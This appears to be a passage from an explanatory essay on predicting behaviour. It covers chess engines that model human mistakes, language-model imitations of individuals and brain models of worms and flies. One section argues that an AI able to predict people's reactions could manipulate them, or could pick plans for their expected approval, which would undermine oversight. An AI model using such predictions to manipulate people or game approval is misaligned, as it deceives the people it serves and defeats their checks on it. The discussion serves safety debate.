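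Some positions do recur, though, and Johnson's data give a rough estimate of the limit on prediction for those. For each rating band, he recorded what people played in positions that had come up more than 1,000 times with the same recent moves. A model given only the position, the recent moves and the band can do no better than predict the most popular move. Johnson tried this on the April 2026 games and was right 52.4% of the time. His network, which also had the clock and the exact rating, was right 53.0% of the time in the same positions. It had essentially reached the limit, and would have needed information about the individual player to do much better. However, these positions made up only 3.2% of the test, and most came from openings and endgames. Players in an opening often have several equally good moves, so the limit in other positions could be higher.

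To model individual players, the Maia team trained one of its networks further on a single player's games. The best of these personal models correctly predicted 65% of its player's moves. For players with at least 10,000 recorded games, personal models were more accurate than the general network for the player's rating, by over four percentage points on average. For players with fewer games, the general network often did better.

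Recognising a player takes far fewer games than building a model of one. The Maia team trained personal models for 400 players and tested which model best predicted each set of unlabelled games. According to Microsoft Research, the player's own model predicted best for 86% of sets with ten games and 98% of sets with 100. The 10,000 games go into building a model, while the ten are used only to choose between finished models. Ten games contain a few hundred moves, so even a model that is only slightly better than the others on each move will usually predict the whole set best.

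A later system, Maia4All, needs much less data to model a player. Monroe and colleagues describe it as starting from prototype players and adjusting to a new player's games. Johnson says it needs 20 games. That is still more than most people will ever play against one opponent.

### Giving away a queen

A model of human error is most useful to a program that is losing. In odds chess, the stronger player starts with one or more pieces missing. An engine without its queen will lose against perfect play, and traditional engines use minimax, which assumes that the opponent makes the best reply at every turn.

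This assumption does little harm in an equal position, where the engine misses only some chances to profit from its opponent's mistakes. It matters more in a lost position, because the engine can then win or draw only if its opponent makes a mistake.

Suppose an engine is a rook down and has two possible moves. After the quiet move, almost any sensible play wins for the human, who goes wrong 5% of the time. After the complicated move, the human must find the only good reply four times in a row, with an 80% chance each time. The chance of finding all four is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, so the complicated move gives the engine a chance in 59% of games. But if the complicated move loses slightly more material against perfect replies, an engine that expects such replies will choose the quiet one.

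Ordinary Stockfish did badly against an amateur when it started without its queen. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated about 1100 on the scale of the international chess federation FIDE, lost only one game in ten against it. Titotal planned to avoid large blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity, until the extra queen decided the game. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal won about 2% of the time. Titotal suggested that a grandmaster might do better than an engine when playing with such a handicap, because a grandmaster could set traps that an amateur would find difficult.

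Volunteers have since taught Leela to do something similar. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote that in odds chess, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the side giving odds must often accept an even worse position. That could mean giving up a few more pawns to create winning chances.

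In 2024 the project began training networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that in the training games Leela played without a knight, and with contempt switched on, against an engine that emulated strong human play. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says, with some uncertainty, that these opponents were Maia networks. The new network then played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing two and losing two.

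Modelling human mistakes may not explain all of this improvement. Ordinary Leela networks had rarely seen positions with so many pieces missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), they sometimes evaluated a position as though absent bishops were still on the board. Training on odds games would have helped reduce such errors regardless of the opponent.

A later change to the search is better evidence, because it altered how the program expected its opponent to play. Longer searches improved the odds bots' play only up to a point, after which they began to play like ordinary engines. *Search-contempt* (2025) explains why. On each of the opponent's turns, the search first divides its visits among several plausible replies, then concentrates on the strongest as it gathers more information. A long search therefore treats a fallible opponent as a perfect one,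 and the program rejects its own best traps. *Search-contempt* freezes the distribution of the opponent's replies after a set number of visits, while the program continues to search its own moves. With this change, the bots gained about 150 rating points against people online.

### The match in Jerusalem

The Leela developers tested their bots under stricter conditions in November 2025, against 19 strong players at a chess club in Jerusalem. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. The bot moved at blitz speed on home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once. It started without a rook in 31 of the 38 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the bot won 18 of these games, drew eight and lost five.

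With draws counted as half a point, the bot scored 71% against opponents with an average FIDE rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, this is a lead of 155 points, or a performance rating of 2321. The true figure may be higher, because 12 of the 17 players who faced rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players' ratings often lag behind their strength.

The bot performed even better against titled players, at 2417. It is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows a draw by repetition when the opening goes well for the human. Weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on. The bot could probably have beaten some of the weaker players if its settings had matched their strength.

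In the 18 games that the bot won, its opponents rarely lost through a single obvious blunder. The bot kept the position so complicated that they eventually missed something. More time helps people avoid such mistakes. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the same bot, starting without a rook, had a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. However, this rating is the developers' own estimate, and the two groups of opponents were very different.

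The bots have also played more than a million games online, but these results are harder to interpret. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* plots them by the human's rating and the missing pieces, and suggests that they may overstate the bot's strength. People who start winning consistently tend to stop or choose a harder challenge, while people who keep losing carry on out of curiosity. The bot also moves quickly, and people may copy its pace and play worse than usual. A commenter added that players probably resign sooner, since the games don't affect their ratings and the bot always accepts a rematch. One person who played more than a thousand games produced a visible spike in the chart for players rated 1400 to 1499.

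People can also learn how the bot plays. In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 blitz games against a bot that gives up its queen in return for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed. The American grandmaster Jeffery Xiong had a losing record on his first day but finished ahead by 20 to 14, and he said earlier practice against the queen-odds bot had helped a lot. The bot cannot adapt to him, because it learned from a model of strong players in general. A version that first analyzed its opponent's past games could look for that person's particular mistakes.

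### Kasparov's model of Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov had similarly tried to exploit a computer's weaknesses in the 1990s, by steering Deep Blue towards the slow strategic positions he thought it misjudged. In 1996 he lost the first game and then won the match 4–2.

Kasparov took a similar approach in 1997 against a much improved Deep Blue. He won the first game but lost the match 3.5 to 2.5, becoming the first reigning world champion to lose a match to a computer. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that limited his counterplay, the kind of move he had expected a computer to miss.

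Six games are too few to show whether Kasparov's approach was a mistake overall, and it may have hurt him less than the improvements to the machine did. But his model described the Deep Blue of 1996 better than the one he now faced, and he had little chance to correct it, because he had no games by the new version to study before the match and IBM's team could adjust the machine between games. Maia's developers, by contrast, could check its predictions against millions of games.

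## Particular people imitated by language models

Each personal chess model needed thousands of games by one player and could predict only that player's chess. Researchers can make a language model answer as a particular person on almost any subject, using much less material about that person. A language model is a program that has learned to assign probabilities to the next word or part of a word from a vast amount of text. In much of that text, people give opinions, explain decisions and describe themselves, so the model has learned which views and habits tend to go together.

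A researcher can get a language model to imitate particular people in two ways. The first is to write a prompt that gives information about a person, asks a question and tells the model to answer as that person would. This doesn't change the model, so the same model can imitate a retired nurse with one prompt and a student with the next. The second is fine-tuning, or training the model further on records of what people said or did, so that its probabilities move towards their behaviour.

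### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, prompted a language model to imitate 1,052 Americans. Each person first talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed a script by sociologists that began with the person's life story, and it added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

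For each participant, Park and colleagues put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a prompt and had GPT-4o answer the same questions. They then divided the model's accuracy by the participant's own consistency, because people don't always give the same answers twice. Suppose the model matches Maria's answers on 122 of the 177 survey questions, or 69%, and Maria repeats 144 of her own answers, or 81%, when she takes the survey again. Her model's normalised accuracy is 122/144, or 0.85.

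These numbers are close to the real averages, which were 68.85% and 81.25%. The paper's best-known result is that the models were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. The models still got nearly a third of the answers wrong, though the 85% is easy to misread as the share they got right. Random guessing would have scored 27%, or 0.33 after normalisation. Models given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71, and the interview raised this to 0.85.

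Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose that on some questions Maria gives her usual answer 80% of the time and one other answer 20% of the time. Her two sets of answers will agree on 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 68%, of these questions. A model that always gave her usual answer would match her on 80% of them, for a normalised accuracy of 0.80/0.68, or 1.18.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given only the interview, it matched 69.4% of survey answers, hardly more than GPT-4o, though on a slightly different set of questions. Adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised this by about three percentage points. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being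 a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The money games went much worse. Players decided, for instance, how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. No prompt, however detailed, predicted their choices more closely than guessing the group's average for everyone. The imitations also behaved too much like players who care only about their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people think of themselves without revealing what they do when money is at stake. (Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people.)

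### Telling people apart

Companies now sell imitations of this kind as "digital twins". Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested them on questions further removed from what the model had been told. The 1,784 participants had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. Each twin was a language model with one person's answers in its prompt. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, which covered subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods and measured 164 outcomes in total.

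Peng and colleagues scored accuracy as 1 minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the answer scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows how well the twins predicted who would answer higher or lower than others.

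| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A model given no information about the person achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement over random answers. Once the model had the 14 demographic facts, adding the 500 answers made no significant difference to accuracy. The 500 answers raised the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

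This is compatible with a normalised accuracy of 0.85 because the studies measured different things. Suppose almost everyone agrees with one statement and almost everyone rejects another. A model that always predicts the majority answer will get most of Maria's answers right, and most of her neighbour's, but it can't predict where the two of them differ. Predicting the majority answer raises Park and colleagues' accuracy but not Peng and colleagues' correlation, which compares people on one question at a time.

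The questions differed too. The General Social Survey is famous, so Peng and colleagues suspected that the language models had been trained on its results. It also resembles the material in the richer prompts, since one survey attitude is a good clue to another. In their revision, Park and colleagues checked for the faults that Peng and colleagues had found. An imitation based on demographics agreed with the model's generic answers 75% of the time and with the person only 61%. When the prompt included the interview and survey answers, the imitation agreed with the generic answers 64% of the time and with the person 73%. So a detailed prompt can make a model imitate an individual, at least on questions close to what the prompt contains. Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion would be a waste of money if the aim was to predict exercise.

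### Predicting the average

A model that can't tell people apart might still predict a group's average well if its overestimates for some people cancel its underestimates for others. The digital twins' errors didn't cancel very well. Their average answer to a question typically differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues say is about as accurate as asking ten real people. Adding more twins wouldn't help much, since they all come from the same language model and share its biases. Their answers also varied less than people's did.

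A model can predict how a population will answer without imitating individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts how groups of people will divide among the possible answers, trained without interviews or any individual's records. On unfamiliar questions from familiar surveys, its error was about 4.5%, meaning that this share of a group would have had to change their answer to make the prediction exactly right. Assuming that every group answers like its country as a whole gave an error of 5.6%. On a separate test with new questions, the model's error was 4.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, had an error of 3.3%.

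Experiments measure a different kind of average, the difference that a treatment makes. Imitations can reproduce the order of these effects while getting their size badly wrong. In Park and colleagues' revised analysis of five experiments, the effects in the most detailed imitations correlated at 0.92 with the effects in people but were typically 4.9 times too large. Because the number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, a researcher who relied on an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

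### Centaur

Surveys mostly record what people say about themselves. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The training data, Psych-101, consists of written records of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. Each record gives the instructions, then what the participant saw and chose at every step. Many of the experiments involve gambling on imaginary slot machines, learning categories or remembering lists.

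Centaur predicts each choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far in the session, without any information about the participant's background. Binz and colleagues tested it on the tenth of participants they had kept out of the training data, and on experiments that differed from those in the training data. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made, calculated from the study's likelihood scores.

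| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Model built for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines after training on two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

The third row makes the description look slightly better than it should, since Psych-101 includes some tasks with more than three machines. Centaur lost to the specialised models in only one of the familiar experiments. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind, and this claim attracted most of the criticism.

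*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, first raised the objection that Centaur takes shortcuts. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They first removed the instructions, and then removed everything except the participant's past choices. Given only those choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. In a third test, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time. Centaur did not follow this instruction, and still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. They concluded that it doesn't understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

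The third test is less damaging to Centaur than it sounds. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what a participant would do, and the rest of the record showed that the participant did not always choose J. A good predictor should disregard an instruction that the participant is plainly ignoring. Centaur's predictions also got significantly worse in all three tests, so it had been using the text that Liu and Ding removed.

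Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, give better evidence on this point. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic wording, but kept the past choices. This removed 76% of what the models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than chance. Past choices alone can't explain how well such models predict.

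Their other results give less support to the idea of a general model of behaviour. On familiar experiments, a model with less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters could match it. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, only three of the fourteen models predicted better than the best language model with no such training. The larger models did transfer better, and Centaur is much larger than any of them. Oh and Gobet recommend using these models to estimate how predictable behaviour is in a given type of experiment, so that psychologists can see how much their theories could improve. They don't regard the models as theories.

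### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

Centaur's scores measure how well it predicts each choice given the participant's real earlier choices. An artificial participant has to make a whole series of choices by itself. Suppose a person plays the left slot machine 55 times, notices that the right one now pays better, and plays that one 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets only one of the 99 predictions after the first choice wrong. But if the same model plays alone and starts on the left, it never switches.

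Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a milder form of this problem in Centaur. They had it play a game in which the better of two machines changes halfway through. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. They compared its play with that of a simple learning model, not with people's. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning, Centaur made many more errors than people do. It hadn't been trained on that test, and a specialised model was better at both predicting and imitating people.

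The two teams reached different conclusions about a third task, which involves choosing between slot machines. People explore unfamiliar machines more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, explored in a humanlike way. Namazova and colleagues measured how often it chose the better machine and found no such effect of the number of turns. Both results could be right because the measures differed, but the second should probably worry anyone planning to replace participants with Centaur.

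Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, looked for behaviour that no person could produce. O'Grady (2025) reports in a news story for Science that critics found Centaur recalled far more digits than a person could and gave superhuman reaction times. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* puts its digit span at up to 256. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Binz and colleagues never put the model through severe tests, which it would be likely to fail if it didn't work like a mind.

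Others object to treating the records as if they were the experiments. In a go/no-go task, people have to press a button quickly for some signals and hold back for others. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that Centaur gets a written version of this task, which the human participants never received. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) goes further and argues that Centaur has only ever done one task, continuing stories about experiments. On this view, its success across 160 experiments doesn't show that it has anything like a general mind, though it may become very good at predicting how the stories continue.

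A predictor doesn't have to work like its target. Namazova and colleagues make this point with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. The complaints about theory are strong objections to calling Centaur an explanation of the mind, but its failures when it acts alone are more serious for prediction.

Binz's team doesn't seem to have published a reply to these critics. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the team had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's study by publication. The original paper contains a partial answer to the charge that Centaur can predict any regular sequence. In one study, participants predicted either other people's choices in simple games or those of an artificial player with matched statistics. Centaur was right about the human choices 64% of the time and about the artificial ones 35%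 of the time, as in the original results with people.

Later work also suggests that imperfect artificial participants can be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents ran fifty experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and developed theories from the results. The paper reports that such theories can also hold for people, based on ten experiments with real participants.

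### Psychological modelling learned from text

The model predicts Maria's answers from a transcript of what she said and a general knowledge of how people who say such things tend to answer. This is psychological modelling, learned from records of behaviour as Maia's was. People who build these systems usually call them simulations, although the systems don't copy anything from Maria's brain.

The failures fit this description too. With no information about Maria, a language model starts from a generic prediction of how a person would answer. Each fact about her in the prompt should move the prediction towards her own answer, but the digital twins' predictions moved too little. In the money games, the imitations erred towards the choices of a calculating player, as if the model had calculated the sensible choice without then correcting for how people behave.

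### Should AI systems model people closely?

*Relative Abstracted Agency* argues that AI systems should not simulate humans or build detailed mechanistic models of them. Audere gives two reasons, both of which predate the post.

A sufficiently faithful copy of a person might itself be able to suffer. Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". To predict how people would react to something frightening, an AI could run thousands of detailed copies of them, frighten them all, and then delete them. It could do this without any cruel intent if it were indifferent to the copies' suffering.

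The second is manipulation. A machine that can predict how someone will respond to every possible sentence can search for the one that produces a particular response. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a "behaviorist genie", an AI that is allowed to model the physical world in detail but not minds. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, urges researchers to look for AI designs that do useful work without modelling people, partly out of concern for oversight. People's approval is an independent check on a plan if the machine that made it knows nothing about people, but a machine that can predict what they will approve may have chosen its plan for that reason.

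An obvious reply is that a machine can't serve people without understanding them. It might design a heat-resistant alloy without a model of people, but it couldn't comfort someone, teach a child or foresee that a family would object to having its house demolished. A strict ban would therefore remove some of the knowledge that keeps a machine from doing harm by accident. Audere's version would remove less, since it would restrict only the most detailed methods and allow psychological modelling.

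Another reply is that present systems are far from being copies of people. Even the best imitations in Park and colleagues' study got more than a quarter of people's survey answers wrong, and an interview contains none of the measurements that copying a nervous system would require. This is a good answer to the worry about copying Maria, but it leaves open whether a language model could have experiences of its own, whoever it was imitating.

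The worries about suffering and manipulation also call for different limits. A plain list of Maria's answers would predict her survey perfectly, but no one would think the list could suffer. Whether a model can suffer depends on what goes on inside it, so its accuracy is a poor guide. The risk of manipulation does depend on accuracy, and a crude model that predicts her reactions well is as dangerous as a faithful copy. Restricting simulation while allowing psychological modelling is therefore a sensible response to the worry about suffering, but it could do very little about manipulation.

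### Personal information and persuasion

Audere lists rhetorical persuasion as an example of psychological modelling, which implies that a speaker who knows the listener better should persuade better. Experiments have tested a limited version of this idea by giving a language model some facts about the person it is meant to persuade.

The benefits of tailoring messages to particular people have mostly been small. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored political messages to up to nine of a reader's characteristics. On average, these messages were no more persuasive than a single well-written message shown to everyone.

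In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues put personal information in the prompt and also fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which included such information. They trained a second model to pick the most persuasive reply, again with personal information in about half of its training conversations. The information covered the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, along with age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. According to the survey, the resulting gain in persuasion was comparatively small.

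*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies in which language models wrote better charity appeals than people did. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, possibly because the second matched writers and recipients more closely. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

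Current language models evidently don't need to know much about people to persuade them. A rule against using personal data would leave them most of their persuasive power, because most of it comes from arguments and wording that work on people in general. The results with digital twins suggest why tailoring adds so little. Having 500 of a person's answers barely improved predictions of how that person would answer an unfamiliar question, so a list of nine characteristics is unlikely to show which argument will persuade them.

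These experiments don't test the danger that Yudkowsky and Audere had in mind, which is a machine with a far more accurate model of its listener. The survey also found that personalisation can be especially effective in conversation, where the model can respond to what the person says. A system that talked to someone every day for a year would have much more information about them than a two-hour interview provides. It could also try an argument, see how the person reacts, and correct its model before trying another.

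## The nervous systems of worms and flies

Language models can imitate a person's survey answers without any information about that person's brain, whereas mechanistic modelling starts from the nervous system. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* should be one of the easiest animals to model this way. It is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, and biologists can identify the same neurons in each worm. They published a wiring diagram of its nervous system in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a complete simulation that predicts what a living worm will do.

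At first the wiring diagram was incomplete. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), it had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and earlier attempts to fill it assumed without good reason that a few neurons were typical of others. Researchers have since mapped the wiring of several worms, but even a complete wiring diagram still leaves out much of what determines how signals travel.

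### What the worm's wiring leaves out

A wiring diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons connect and at how many points. Most of these points are chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next. The diagram doesn't show how strongly a synapse acts or its sign (whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron). Biologists can estimate the sign from the genes a neuron uses, but they can get it wrong. The worm's neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, yet it excites AIY because it also releases another chemical, a neuropeptide.

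Neuropeptides can also carry signals between neurons that aren't wired together, by drifting through the fluid between cells to any neuron with the right receptor. Connections change with experience and the state of the body. A hungry fly has the same wiring as a well-fed one, but its sugar-sensing neurons respond differently.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured the signals between neurons directly. They engineered worms with neurons that respond to a beam of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron and recorded which others responded. The results from 113 worms cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

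They then tried to predict these responses with a model based on the wiring, using signs estimated from genes. When the model predicted a large response, the real one tended to be larger. But the overall agreement was poor. The model scored below 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average response for every pair. The agreement was still poor when Randi and colleagues let the strength and sign of each wired connection take whatever value best fitted the measurements.

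Some of the missing signals were neuropeptides. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay silent. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, these responses were weak or absent. The wiring also predicted signals better in the mutants than in normal worms, though still not well.

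Part of the mismatch could come from the model, which relies on assumptions about timing and other properties of neurons. But many directly wired pairs showed no functional connection, and this comparison doesn't depend on a model. The measured atlas was also better than the wiring at predicting which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms.

Even the atlas is far from a prediction of behaviour. The worms were immobilised during the recordings, and the engineered worms crawled at about a seventh of normal speed when free to move. The responses also varied between worms and between trials in the same worm.

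OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the whole animal, has not produced a program that can predict a living worm's behaviour in general. A more recent model, in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), covers only a core group of neurons that help control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. Without input, the simulated forward neurons settle at a higher level of activity than the reversal neurons, which fits other evidence that the worm's network is biased towards crawling forwards. This result predicts a general tendency, but not when a particular worm will turn round.

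Biologists can predict some behaviour from a very small part of the nervous system. If they activate a worm's AVA neurons, it tends to back up, and they can predict this without modelling the other 300 neurons. Audere expected mechanistic modelling to suit targets like the worm, but the biologist's superior intelligence doesn't make up for the missing measurements.

### A fly brain built from identical neurons

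In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) made many correct predictions from little more than the wiring of the fruit fly's brain. That brain has more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses, which should make it much harder to model than a worm's nervous system.

They used a leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest models of a neuron. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. When a neuron fires, it pushes the voltage of every neuron it connects to, upwards if it is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. The push is proportional to the number of synapses between the two neurons. It fades within milliseconds, and the voltage then leaks back to its resting level. But if enough pushes arrive close together to raise the voltage to −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets, and cannot fire again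 for 2.2 milliseconds. With the model's settings, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

Shiu and colleagues gave all 127,400 neurons in the model the same resting level, threshold and timing, and gave every synapse the same strength. They ignored the neurons' shapes, neuropeptides, hunger, and gap junctions, which pass electrical current directly between neurons. They assumed a neuron stays silent unless something activates it. To decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, they used a program that predicts which chemical the neuron releases.

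All but one of the model's settings came from earlier research. The researchers set the remaining one, the strength of a synapse, by adjusting it until activating the sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly a result of this adjustment, but it also depends on the real wiring. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 versions.

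In their largest test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in the model, then used light to activate the same types in living flies.

| Model's prediction | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Will lift | 10 | 1 |
| Will not lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but someone who predicted that the proboscis would never lift would have been right 87% of the time. The better evidence is that 10 of the 11 types the model predicted would lift the proboscis did so. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding this test.

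Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that activating them would instead suppress feeding, except when the fly tasted strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both parts. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, which would be hard to guess from the synapse counts.

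Most of the failures had identifiable causes. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, perhaps because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron. The model cannot reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest, so Phantom has no activity to suppress. The model was also wrong about Usnea, a neuron that probably depends on neuropeptides. Its predictions also depended on which connections were treated as excitatory and which as inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues assumed that the neurotransmitter glutamate is inhibitory, and when they made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

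These results don't show that a fly's wiring reveals more than a worm's. Randi and colleagues tested the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied circuits and didn't expect their model's exact firing rates to be accurate. The worm's small body may also make drifting neuropeptides unusually effective.

### Many settings for the same wiring

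Shiu and colleagues assumed that the unknown properties of neurons were the same for every neuron. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates these properties, for the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. It has only 734 unknown numbers, because neurons of the same type are assumed to share the same properties.

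They trained the network to estimate motion in video clips, adjusting the 734 numbers to reduce its errors while keeping the wiring fixed. They didn't use recordings from flies to fit the numbers. Instead, they assumed that the circuit is for detecting motion and does this well, which adds something like Dennett's design stance to a mechanistic model.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with experimental results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to light appearing, and others to light disappearing. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also identified the two families of neurons that detect motion. When the researchers kept the wiring but set the unknown numbers at random, the model still predicted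 preferences for light and dark well, but it predicted the direction of motion poorly. Training without the detailed wiring didn't work well either.

The 50 versions had identical wiring and learned the same task, but they didn't all reach the same solution. In real flies, a type of neuron called T4c responds to upward motion. In some versions it did too, but in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 for the three groups, so the versions with the correct solution performed only slightly better. A modeller with no recordings from real flies could easily have chosen a version with the wrong solution.

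Two circuits with the same wiring diagram can behave differently. Suppose neuron C receives ten excitatory synapses from A and ten inhibitory synapses from B. When A and B fire together, C becomes more active if A's synapses are twice as strong as B's, and less active if B's are twice as strong as A's. The diagram doesn't show which synapses are stronger, but a single recording of C would reveal this.

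Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in artificial networks. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" with the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. The wiring alone often did not determine how the network would behave. According to the abstract of a talk listed by World Wide (2024), however, recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity, and the theory can help researchers choose which neurons to record.

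The ambiguity is smaller when each neuron connects to few others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this by reconstructing artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, using the networks' wiring but not their connection strengths. The reconstructions' activity correlated with the original's at 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed, but at only 0.38 when four-fifths did. Real brains are sparsely wired, which makes reconstruction easier.

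### Flies with virtual bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it the first "embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors".

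The brain is based on Shiu and colleagues' model. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how Eon connected the brain to a virtual body with 87 joints. When the body touches food or gets dust on its antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes the activity of a few output neurons to the body. Two types of output neuron control turning, one controls forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding.

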